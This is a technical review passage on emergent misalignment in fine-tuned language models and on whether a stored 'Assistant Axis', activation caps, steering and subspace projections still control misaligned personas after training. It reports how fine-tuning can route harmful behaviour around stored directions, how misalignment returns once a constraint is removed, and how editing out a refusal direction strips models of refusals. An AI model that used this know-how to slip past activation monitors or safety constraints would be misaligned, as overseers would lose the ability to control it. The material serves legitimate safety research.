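Different harmful datasets shift a model in partly different directions. A stored direction that detects the shift from one dataset can miss much of the shift from another, because the second shift is largely perpendicular to it. The Assistant Axis is not tied to one bad character, which helps here only if all the shifts lead away from the Assistant.

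### A stored axis that kept working

The best evidence that an axis can stay useful through further training concerns reasoning rather than character. Some models can answer in a thinking mode, where they first write out long reasoning, or in a direct mode, where they skip it. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) subtracted the average activation in the direct mode from the average in the thinking mode, the same method that produces the Assistant Axis. They then trained three models to solve mathematics problems in the direct mode and asked how much of the improvement came from shifting towards the thinking mode.

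Qwen3-8B, one of the models, got 17.8% of its direct-mode answers right on 120 competition problems before training, and 47.2% after 500 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. By then, its average direct-mode activation had moved about two-thirds of the way to the thinking-mode average, which had hardly changed. This movement was almost entirely along the stored axis (cosine 0.95).

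Liu and Honavar then reversed the movement while the trained model was answering. Subtracting the entire average movement lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Subtracting only the part along the stored axis lowered it by 12.3 points, or 84% of the full correction. For a copy of the model saved after 200 steps, the figure was 95%. They conclude that the axis measured before training "remains the right one" afterwards.

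The comparison is a weaker test than it appears, because two corrections with a cosine of 0.95 are only 18 degrees apart and were bound to have similar effects. The full correction also removed only half of the 29.4-point improvement. The rest must come from something that an average shift at one layer does not capture, possibly a change in how later layers respond.

A different test gives stronger support. When Liu and Honavar pushed the trained model further along the old axis, its accuracy rose to 55.3%, almost the same as the untrained model's 55.7% in thinking mode, so the old axis could still produce its original effect.

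After 500 steps, the axis had nevertheless turned by 26 degrees and lost more than half its length, because the two modes had moved closer together. On a scale where the original direct mode sits at 0 and the original thinking mode at 1, a threshold of 0.5 separated the two before training. Afterwards the direct mode was at about two-thirds and the thinking mode slightly above 1. The original direction still separated the modes, but both were now above the threshold. If fine-tuning brought the Assistant and other characters closer together in the same way, a cap would need a new threshold even if its direction were still good.

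Liu and Honavar also tried clamping the projection to the original direct-mode average. Across 15 trained versions of the three models, clamping reversed less of the improvement than subtraction did and produced more repetitive text. They suspect clamping harms coherence by removing the normal variation between tokens. A cap removes less of that variation and should do less damage, but they did not test one.

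### Personas before and after harmful training

The most direct test so far is a small, preliminary project that measured the Assistant Axis before and after the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. It covered Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with three to five fine-tuned versions in each family, and compared average activations for 48 to 200 roles per family. Two narrowly fine-tuned models served as controls. Neither became misaligned, but one became incoherent because of a prompt-format mismatch.

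In each fine-tuned model, one common shift accounted for most of the roles' movement, and no role moved in the opposite direction. The aligned control shifted in the same way, so a common shift is a sign of fine-tuning in general, not of misalignment.

A shift that every role shares cancels out of the axis. If the default state d moves by Δd, and the average role r̄ moves by Δr, the new axis is

a′ = (d + Δd) − (r̄ + Δr) = a + (Δd − Δr)

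The axis changes only if the default state moves differently from the average role. Suppose the default state starts at (4, 0) and the average role at (0, 0), which makes the axis (4, 0). Fine-tuning moves both by (−1, 2), and moves the default state by a further (−1.5, 1). The default state is now at (1.5, 3) and the average role at (−1, 2), so the new axis is (2.5, 1). The default state's extra movement alone has shortened the axis by about a third and turned it by 22 degrees.

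The researchers measured this extra movement as an excess, the distance a role moved along the original axis minus the median for all the roles. A negative excess means that a role slid further from the Assistant end than most. For the default state, this is almost the same as a shortening of the axis along its old direction, as the formula shows. (The formula uses a mean where the researchers used a median, but the choice made very little difference to their results.)

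In every family, models whose Assistant had a more negative excess gave more misaligned answers. The excess of the default state, with no role assigned, closely followed that of the Assistant role. The relationship kept its sign in 99.9% of 1,000 repeat calculations, each using a random half of the roles, so it does not depend on the choice of roles. But resampling roles does not solve the problem of having few models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful significance test.

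This is fairly good news for activation capping, because the movement most closely tied to misalignment was a fall along the stored axis, which a cap is designed to reverse. However, if part of the common shift also lies along the axis, the cap will need a new threshold.

Fine-tuning also turned the axis. The aligned control's axis turned the least within its model family, but the incoherent control's axis turned as much as those of the misaligned models. A large turn therefore suggests that something has gone wrong with a model, but it doesn't show that the model has become harmful.

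Part of the axis's rotation may come from the text rather than the network. The activations are averaged over answers that each model wrote itself, and garbled answers would produce unusual activations even in an unchanged network. Running the original model on the fine-tuned model's answers would separate the two effects. If the axis rotated just as far in the original model, the new text would be the cause.

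Besides shifting together, the roles moved relative to one another. With the common shift subtracted, a single component accounted for 17% to 54% of the remaining movement, compared with 1% to 3% in matched random data. Some of this organised movement can leave the axis unchanged, because the axis depends only on the default state and the average role. For example, if the demon and angel roles moved equally far in opposite directions, their average would not change.

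After fine-tuning, the characters varied along more dimensions in both the control and the misaligned models, whereas we would expect persona collapse to make them more alike.

The researchers had hoped to separate two explanations of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning might make every character behave worse, or it might make the model slip into a bad character more readily. They linked the common shift to the first explanation and the excess to the second. The shift in the aligned control weakens the first link, and the researchers accept that their measurements may not separate the two. They also found no significant relationship between how often a model misbehaved in its assigned roles and how often it misbehaved in general, but this comparison is rough because their role-play instructions could have affected different models differently.

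Steering activations against the common shift reduced misaligned answers across the Qwen family but failed in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the direction that separated aligned from misaligned answers. Steering against the default state's extra movement also reduced misalignment, though less effectively. The largest change in Llama was therefore not the one that governed behaviour, which is broadly consistent with the results of Vetter and colleagues. A cap could activate constantly in response to such a shift without preventing the harmful answers.

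### LoRA, full fine-tuning and an older direction

The training method also affects which way a model's activations move. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured how its activations moved relative to their misaligned-persona direction. The original and fine-tuned models read identical answers, so differences in wording could not affect the result. Drake and Eberstadt had derived the direction from the main set of answers. The second set contained the original model's answers to 20 other questions.

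| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine of movement with the direction, main texts | The same, second texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the main texts, LoRA moved the model towards the misaligned persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On the second set, every version moved away, so the difference in direction is not reliable. The order of the versions was the same on both sets, with full fine-tuning always furthest from the misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately and so reuses an existing bad character, while full fine-tuning can learn a dedicated solution. An adapter's learning rate also affects how far it trains, so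 rank is not the only factor.

Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the misaligned persona about as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code, so movement away from that persona is not a sign of good training. Over four training runs, the average cosines on the main texts were −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code.

The rank-1 adapter shows that an average can be misleading. It produced the most misaligned answers, yet its activations on the second set of texts had moved slightly away from the misaligned persona. Anyone who checked the model only on answers like those in the second set would have seen no sign of the misalignment.

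Much of the remaining movement was back towards the pretrained model. Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction from the pretrained version of Qwen to the post-trained one. Training on either secure or insecure code, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, moved the post-trained model back along this direction, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80. That accounts for more than half of the movement's squared length. They had left out the special markers that normally structure a chat, which would make this reversal likely. The reversal is another shift that harmful and harmless training share, and it may help to explain why the roles moved together in the before-and-after comparison.

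Another of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments is closer to using a stored axis, because its direction was measured before any harmful fine-tuning. They asked the original post-trained model to act as either an evil or an ethical assistant and took the difference between its average activations in the two roles. Steering along this direction made 11.5% of that model's answers misaligned, compared with none for a random direction of the same length. They then projected the direction out of a version of the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. This did not reduce the rate of misaligned answers, which was 21.0% before and 27.3% after. Projecting out a direction derived from the fine-tuned model itself cut the rate to 10.1%.

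The older direction could produce misalignment, but the fine-tuned model did not appear to depend on it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can bypass a stored direction, either by moving activations perpendicular to it or by changing what later layers respond to. A weakness of the test is that the layer chosen for the older direction was the last one, where projecting the direction out acts almost directly on the output. Removing it at every layer reduced misaligned answers to 7.6%, but only 26% of the answers were then coherent prose.

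The mismatch also appeared in reverse. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction they had derived from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the original post-trained model, at the strength that had worked for the older direction. None of the 800 answers was misaligned. They suggest, but did not test, that the direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model, which may not produce misalignment in the original. Persona directions can evidently depend on the model they are measured in, even when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

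None of these experiments used the Assistant Axis, and projecting out a bad trait is a different operation from capping a good one. But they do show that a direction that steers a healthy model may not control a fine-tuned one.

### Similar activations, different features

Cosine similarity between whole activations can give a false impression of stability. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, each on one of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Given the same test examples, the original and fine-tuned models produced activations with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at all three layers that Chopra examined.

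The sparse autoencoder features changed more than the raw activations did. Chopra passed both sets of activations through autoencoders fitted to the original model and compared the lists of active features. At layer 22 of 26, after training on the sentence task, the cosine between these lists was 0.557, compared with 0.960 for the raw activations. After training on refusals, the cosine was 0.707 for the features and 0.980 for the raw activations.

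A raw cosine of 0.96 leaves room for a change as large as the switch between two modes of answering. For two activations of equal length, it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees and a difference of 28% of their length. In the untrained Qwen3-8B that Liu and Honavar studied, the average activations of the thinking and direct modes were only 11 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.98. The cosine stays high even between states with very different behaviour because all the activations in a model share a large common component. The angles from the two studies are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and Chopra compared individual tokens while Liu and Honavar compared averages.

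The sparse figure probably errs in the other direction, overstating the change. A cosine of 0.557 does not mean that nearly half of the model's concepts have changed. This kind of autoencoder sets a feature to zero whenever its signal falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a signal that drops from 1.05 to 0.95 changes the feature from active to absent, although the activation has barely moved. An autoencoder fitted to the original model may also describe a fine-tuned model's activations less accurately.

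Chopra subtracted the average shift caused by fine-tuning and looked for the main directions in the variation that remained. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of that variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest accounted for only 17% to 33%. The change was therefore spread over more directions late in the network, where Lu and colleagues recommend capping. A cap that uses one stored direction can cover less of such a change there.

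This spread is consistent with movement perpendicular to any single axis, possibly combined with some rotation. Chopra's results do not show which occurred, because the study did not measure a persona direction, used only a very small model, and trained it on ordinary tasks and refusals. It would help to test two things in the fine-tuned models that a high cosine between whole activations does not establish: whether the original Assistant Axis still separates their characters, and whether steering along it still changes their behaviour.

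## Constraining a direction during training

A direction that steers a model before fine-tuning may fail to steer it afterwards. One way to avoid this is to intervene during fine-tuning, while the direction still works.

An intervention on a finished model changes only its activations, but an intervention during training also changes what the model learns. At each step, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error on the training data, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation runs backwards through the network and any intervention in it, so the intervention affects which weight changes reduce the loss. Researchers can remove the intervention once training ends, leaving only its effect on the weights.

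### Three operations and their signs

Let u be the unit direction for an unwanted trait, and let x be the projection on u that the model's own weights produce. At the start of training, x is 0. Suppose the loss is lowest when the later layers receive a projection of 3. Training then changes x until those layers receive 3, or until changing x no longer affects the loss.

| Operation during training | Projection the later layers receive | x after training |
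|---|---|---|
| None | x | 3 |
| Adding 3u (preventative steering) | x + 3 | 0 |
| Projecting out u | 0, whatever x is | 0 |
| Subtracting 2u (steering away) | x − 2 | 5 |

Once the operation stops, the later layers receive x itself. Adding the unwanted direction during training therefore protects the model, while subtracting it makes the problem worse. On a finished model, the same operations have the opposite effects. In this example, training has only one way to fit the data, but in a real model, training could also move x perpendicular to u or change the later layers. The example therefore predicts which way the pressure acts, but not how large the effect will be.

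Chen and others introduced preventative steering in their work on persona vectors, which are directions for single traits such as sycophancy. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) later fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They were concerned that learning unfamiliar facts might also make a model more likely to state things it does not know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination direction from the finished model returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering, which adds the direction during training, reduced hallucination by the same amount and left accuracy at 79%.

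Chen and Arditi also trained the model on its own answers, which gave it nothing new to learn. Adding the sycophancy or hallucination direction during this training pushed the trait below its original level, to about zero. The toy example predicts this drop, because adding 3u drives x to −3 when the data fit best at a projection of 0. The result is good evidence that the weights learn to cancel an added direction.

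The protection can be much weaker. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models directly on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the scores for these traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy scores were still 28% to 76% and hallucination scores 70% to 95%. The protection could be weaker because they steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all layers, or because their training data taught the trait itself.

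Adding the hallucination direction also reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard test, from 61–91% to 4–22%. Much of this drop probably reversed damage from the hallucination data, since models trained on the sycophancy data started at 8–48%. For sycophancy, the changes in safety were smaller, and whether safety improved depended on which of the three safety tests was used. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but their results are a reason to check refusals separately whenever a constraint on some other trait appears to work.

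Projecting out a direction needs no choice of strength. Casademunt and others used this method in concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training. They found candidate directions with principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders, and people interpreted these to decide which to remove. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that removing the leading components without this human interpretation also prevented misalignment but destroyed the skill that the training was meant to teach.

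Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, projecting out only their misaligned-persona direction in a band of late layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers averaged 1.2% over three training runs, compared with 5.1% without the constraint and 5.0% when they projected out a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so about as often as the random control. Like Casademunt and others, they needed a model that had already become misaligned to find the direction.

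### A subspace found before any fine-tuning

Nadaf removed that requirement by using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as released. The model first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. It then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as giving "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Since the response was identical both times, the difference in its activations had to come from the prompt's description of the writer.

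Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. He summarised the differences in each domain with four directions, which together span a subspace. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of what the domains' subspaces shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. This suggests that the model represents a reckless writer in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code.

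For the training experiment, Nadaf built and saved a four-dimensional subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the 48-layer model before any fine-tuning. Adding the leading direction of each subspace to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while nearly all its answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these strengths.

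Nadaf then trained the model with LoRA on risky financial advice and applied the following update at every token and every training step:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the four directions for that layer, which are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The product QQᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies in the subspace, and the update removes it. During backpropagation, the update also removes the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace before the gradient reaches earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off for testing.

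Without the constraint, 27.7% of answers to questions outside the training domain were misaligned. With it, the rate was 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training runs, and the answers were more coherent. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. After a second pass over the data, 0.02% of answers were misaligned with the constraint and 25.3% without it. For a model trained on extreme-sports advice, the rates were 0.0% with the constraint and 25.9% without it.

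The random control is weaker than it looks because a random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space holds on average about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace holds much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might interfere with training, and Nadaf acknowledges that a control for this is missing.

Another possibility is that the projection worked by weakening the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The subspace overlaps the model's assistant direction, the counterpart of the Assistant Axis, with a mean cosine of 0.565, or an angle of about 56 degrees. To test this possibility, Nadaf removed the overlap from the subspace and repeated the training. Misalignment was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 for the unconstrained model.

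This matters for capping because projecting out the part of the subspace outside the assistant direction was enough to prevent misalignment, and a constraint on the assistant direction alone would not constrain that part. Such a constraint might still work in another way, but Nadaf did not test projecting out only the assistant direction.

### What the projection cost

The constrained model also failed to learn the behaviour in its training data. Nadaf measured how often each model gave reckless advice on questions from its own training domain. The constraint reduced the rate from 90.2% to zero, exceeding the maximum drop of five percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance.

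Part of this collapse follows from the measurement. The same judge's alignment score determines both the broad misalignment rate and the rate of reckless financial advice, so anything that raises the score everywhere must lower both. A reckless financial adviser is also one example of the reckless character that the projection blocks, so it may be impossible to block the character and keep the adviser. The experiment cannot show whether the model has avoided misalignment or has lost the ability to portray a bad character at all.

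Switching the projection off before testing restored the persona component that had been removed from the model's activations during training. This adds a further uncertainty, because the model might have learned to give reckless advice only while the component was missing. Testing it with the projection still on would show whether the weights lack the bad behaviour or produce it only under the training conditions.

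A related experiment suggests that constraining training in this way can damage a model's ability to portray bad characters. Nadaf built a subspace of weight changes from three models that had already become misaligned, and stopped a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights within it. The share of misaligned answers fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf also measured how readily the model would portray a capable bad author on request, based on the probabilities it gave to such text. This measure fell from 9.31 to 3.50 with the constraint, but was 9.56 when the same constraint was applied to a random subspace.

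Nadaf also projected the original persona subspace out of the weight gradients instead of the activations, to keep the weights from writing into it. This had no effect on misalignment, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. The model still learned the reckless advice about as well as before. These runs trained only two of the seven types of weight matrix trained in the main experiment, so the fair comparison is with their own unfiltered control.

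The way layers build on one another could explain the difference. Filtering the gradients blocks only direct changes along the persona direction, whereas projecting out the activation removes the component however it arose. Suppose the persona direction is (1, 0) and the filter lets an early layer learn changes only along (0, 1). If a later layer already copies the second coordinate into the first, the activation will still change along the persona direction. Nadaf's measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't show how the component actually arose.

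### When steering away backfires

Drake and Eberstadt provide the strongest warning about training constraints. They fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while subtracting the misaligned-persona direction from the activations. They then stopped the subtraction and tested the models, and found that misalignment had risen at both sizes.

| Operation | Model and training | Data | No constraint | With constraint | Random control |
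|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out one direction | 32B, LoRA | Insecure code | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Projecting out a subspace | 14B, LoRA | Risky financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Steering away | 32B, full fine-tuning | Bad medical advice | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Steering away | 7B, full fine-tuning | Bad medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

All the figures come from three training runs per setting. Nadaf used different questions and a different judge, so the rates can be compared only within a row. Nadaf cites an earlier version of Drake and Eberstadt's paper, which showed the reversal only at 7B and in a single run. In the current version, the reversal appears in every run at both sizes.

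Subtracting a random direction lowered misalignment, perhaps because any large disturbance makes the training data harder to learn from. Measured against that control, the effect of steering away from the persona is larger, with misalignment about 16 percentage points higher at 32B and more than 30 points higher at 7B.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this by saying that the optimiser compensates, as in the last row of the toy example. If a model is trained on harmful advice while its activations are pushed away from the harmful persona, it must learn a stronger version of that persona to fit the data. The stronger version remains when the push stops. Chen and Arditi's result with self-generated data shows the same compensation with the opposite sign. So does *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, a comparison with prompt-based methods, which reports that negative preventative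 steering is an effective way to increase sycophancy.

However, the compensation is not simple arithmetic. In the single 32B run at half the steering strength, 33.5% of answers were misaligned, slightly more than the 31.3% at full strength. Steering towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code also did not increase misalignment, which was 0.50% with or without steering. This training caused almost no misalignment, so preventative steering had nothing to cancel, but the result shows that pushing activations towards a bad character need not teach the model to adopt it.

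Removing a direction helps in some experiments and hurts in others, and the reason is less clear. Drake and Eberstadt think it depends on the data. With insecure code, the bad character is only a shortcut, and a model that cannot use it can learn the coding task directly. As evidence, they found that moving the original model towards the persona reduced its loss more steeply on insecure code than on secure code, while moving it in a random direction made almost no difference. Openly harmful advice is harder to separate from a harmful character. On this view, steering away from the persona opposes part of what the model must learn, so the optimiser counteracts the steering.

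Nadaf instead attributes the difference to the operation. Projecting out sets the component to zero, and no change in the weights can restore it at that layer, whereas subtraction moves the component by a fixed amount, which the weights can learn to reverse. Nadaf's main result supports this explanation, because projecting out prevented misalignment even with risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful.

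The operation therefore looks like the more important factor, but the experiments also differ in training method. LoRA trains only a small adapter, so it may be less able than full fine-tuning to replace the missing component. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt's success in projecting out a direction from a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, but they did this after training, so their result doesn't show how the optimiser would respond. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on the same medical data would settle much of the disagreement.

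### The cap as a training constraint

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model with the Assistant Axis cap switched on. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to models that had already been trained. Meek and colleagues trained through a cap, but they optimised the steering vector and kept the model's weights frozen. Predictions about fine-tuning with the cap on therefore have to rely on its formula and on experiments with similar constraints.

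The cap pushes activations towards the Assistant, as steering away from a harmful character would. That might seem to make it liable to the same reversal, but it treats gradients differently. Let g be the gradient that arrives at the capped activation from the later layers. The gradient that continues to the earlier layers is

g, if ⟨h, v⟩ > τ
g − ⟨g, v⟩v, if ⟨h, v⟩ < τ

The cap leaves the gradient unchanged when the projection is above the threshold, but when it is below, the cap removes the gradient's component along v, as projecting out would. With v = (1, 0), a gradient of (−3, 1) becomes (0, 1). A small change in the activation's component along v would then not affect what the later layers receive, so the optimiser gets no signal to cancel the cap's push. The kind of compensation that followed fixed steering should therefore be weaker at the capped layer. Training would still push the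 model to fit the data in perpendicular directions or by changing the later layers.

The cap would also let some projections fall below the threshold, because different tokens share the same weights. Suppose the threshold is 2, two tokens start with projections of 3 and 2.1, and training on harmful data lowers both by the same amount. The cap soon blocks the training signal from the second token, but the signal from the first keeps changing the shared weights until the first token's projection reaches 2. By then the second token's projection has fallen to 1.1. With the cap on, the later layers receive 2 for both tokens. Nothing in the training raises the second projection again, so if the cap were removed, the later layers would receive 1.1 for that token. A model trained this way might need to keep its cap permanently.

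A penalty avoids this particular weakness because it gives the optimiser a reason to reverse the movement. The closest tested example comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They penalise selected sparse autoencoder features only when these move beyond their level in the original model, in the direction that goes with misalignment. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

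penalty = average over tokens of Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

Here z_k is the activity of feature k in the model under training, and z_k⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model given the same text. For features whose activity falls as misalignment increases, the two terms swap places. Like the cap, this acts on only one side of a limit, but the limit varies from token to token, whereas the cap uses one fixed threshold for each layer.

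Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose only features that, when used for steering, made the original Llama 3.1 8B misbehave and made a misaligned version behave better. They found these features with the financial data, then used them while training the model with LoRA on six kinds of harmful data. At one penalty strength, misalignment outside the training domain fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow behaviour that the data taught declined by only about 4%. This is a much better trade-off than Nadaf's projection achieved, and it shows that preventing broad misalignment need not erase the narrow behaviour. However, misalignment could still return with longer training.

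Researchers have applied other one-sided or banded limits during training, such as the cosine floor Kutsyk and Zieliński used for self-reports. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a penalty that is zero while a trait score stays within a set band, with the score computed from the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Neither limit constrains the default persona.

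BLOCK-EM makes a one-sided constraint on the Assistant Axis worth trying, but it constrained features that had already passed a causal test for misalignment, whereas the axis was built to separate the Assistant from other characters. A useful trial would be to fine-tune copies of one model on the same harmful data, each with a different constraint: the cap, an equivalent penalty, fixed steering towards the Assistant, or a cap on a random direction. Each copy would then answer the same questions with its constraint on and off. If the capped copy behaved well only while the cap was on, the fine-tuning would have taught it the harmful behaviour despite the cap.

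## When behaviour returns although the direction is held

If a model behaves well only while a constraint is on, the constraint is suppressing the bad behaviour without removing its cause. If the cause were gone, the model would behave well with the constraint off, and the old behaviour would be harder to bring back.

Activation capping never changes the weights, so it can only suppress a behaviour. This limitation matters only if someone can switch the cap off, as anyone who runs an open model can, or if the behaviour can return while the cap is on.

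A behaviour can return even when an intervention perfectly controls the component of the activations along the behaviour's direction. Further training can move activations perpendicular to that direction or change how later layers respond to them. A later layer can also restore the controlled component after the intervention.

No study has looked for these effects under a cap. The nearest evidence comes from three studies that tried to control a direction by other means: a projection, an edit to the weights and a penalty during training.

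### Projecting out a subspace after training

Nadaf prevented misalignment completely by projecting a four-dimensional persona subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning. The same projection helped much less when applied to an already misaligned model as it generated answers. It reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative cut of 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the share at 28.2%.

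Nadaf considers it possible that the other two-thirds of the misalignment reaches the output by routes outside the subspace. Another possibility is that the operation is weaker at generation time than during training. His data cannot separate the two explanations.

Projecting at only a few layers could weaken the intervention. Nadaf projected at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer model. Suppose fine-tuning has made every layer add one unit along a persona direction. The projection at layer 30 removes everything built up by then, but the 17 or so layers after it add about 17 more units. All the misalignment could then lie along the stored direction and still survive the projection. Projecting during training was easier because the model's later layers did not yet write the harmful component when training started.

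The stored subspace may also fit the fine-tuned model less well than the original model, where Nadaf measured it. If the relevant directions had rotated slightly, part of the harmful component would lie just outside the subspace, which would be a partial mismatch rather than a separate route.

The projection may work well when only one route leads to the misaligned behaviour. Nadaf applied it to a model whose misalignment had been built from a single steering direction, and none of the model's 2,800 answers was misaligned. However, he lists no misalignment rate for that model without the projection, so the size of the effect is unknown.

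A better test would measure the persona component in the layers after the last projection. If it returned, the next step would be to project it out there too and see whether the remaining misalignment disappeared. This could be difficult, because when Drake and Eberstadt tried to remove a different direction at every layer, most of the resulting answers were no longer coherent prose.

The 36% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a cap would work on a misaligned model. The recommended caps act on 8 or 16 adjacent layers, so the model has less opportunity to rebuild the component between interventions. But a cap controls only one direction at each layer instead of four, and in Qwen and Llama the number of layers after the capped block is about what a harmful component might need to re-emerge.

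### Editing the weights that write a direction

Nadaf also tried to delete the persona subspace from the original model's weights, then tested whether he had removed the cause of misalignment or only suppressed it. His test relies on the prediction that, if an edit has removed the cause, it should take a larger push along the persona direction to make the model favour misaligned answers.

The edit changed six matrices, the two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 that write to the residual stream:

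W ← W − UUᵀW

The columns of U are 12 directions, four from each of the three layers. After the edit, these six matrices can no longer write along any of those directions. Nadaf then added the leading persona direction to the activations at the same three layers, at strengths of up to 30% of a typical activation's length.

He scored the effect as the log ratio of the model's probability of a misaligned answer to that of an aligned one, averaged over 75 prompts. He counted the behaviour as having returned once this score had risen by 4, which multiplies the ratio by about 55. The original and edited models both reached this threshold at a dose of 15%, though the edited model's score rose about 21% faster with the dose. A random direction never reached the threshold.

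When Nadaf remeasured the persona directions in the edited model, about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace he had cleared. He did no training between the edit and the measurement, so the direction had not been relearned, although he describes it as having re-formed there. The model has 96 matrices of the kind he edited, and the 90 he left unchanged could still write along the direction.

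The unchanged dose is also not very surprising, because the push is added directly to the activations and the edited matrices can do little to block it. The test mostly shows that later layers still respond to the persona direction, which the edit was not meant to change. It also measured only the probabilities of prepared answers, so it does not show how often the edited model would write a misaligned answer itself.

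A second edit was closer to what a developer would want because it started with three models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. Nadaf subtracted the part of each model's weight changes that wrote into the persona subspace. This part was about 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it lowered the preference for misaligned answers by at most 0.15 on the same logarithmic scale, whereas fine-tuning had raised it by about 30. The weight changes that caused the misalignment evidently lay almost entirely outside that subspace, even though pushing activations along it strongly affects behaviour.

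These failures do not directly apply to a cap, because a cap checks the activation itself, whichever matrix produced the component. A push away from the Assistant that gets past edited weights would still lower the projection at the capped layers, and the cap would correct it. The experiments suggest that a permanent edit to a few matrices cannot easily replace a cap.

### Refusal returns after further training

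Glass and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after such an edit. They used the edit to suppress refusal, so the behaviour that returned was desirable. The mechanism is still relevant to a cap, where the returning behaviour would be undesirable.

They found a direction d that separates harmful from harmless requests in each of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream to remove or reduce their output along d. Next, they trained the models further in two ways, both of which updated all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from 262,144 example answers to general requests. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, which a separate reward model scored. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

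| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples, roughly 260, were refusals, but they were enough to restore much of a behaviour the models had already learned once. The reinforcement learning also favoured refusal, since the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward. The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning changes models less in general, because the two kinds of training used different data and the supervised training used a learning rate ten times higher.

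To check whether training had undone the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along d at each stage:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The row of weights dᵀW determines how a matrix's inputs affect its output along d, and the double bars denote its length. A recovery of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the matrices write along d as strongly as they did before the edit. The average over all 20 runs was 0.004, but the behaviour hardly changed in many of them. In the five runs where supervised fine-tuning brought refusal back, the average was still only 0.010 and the maximum 0.019.

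In those five runs, training changed the weights along d about 2.5 times as much as along a random direction. But where the edit had removed d completely, the new weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the deleted ones, so they responded to largely different inputs.

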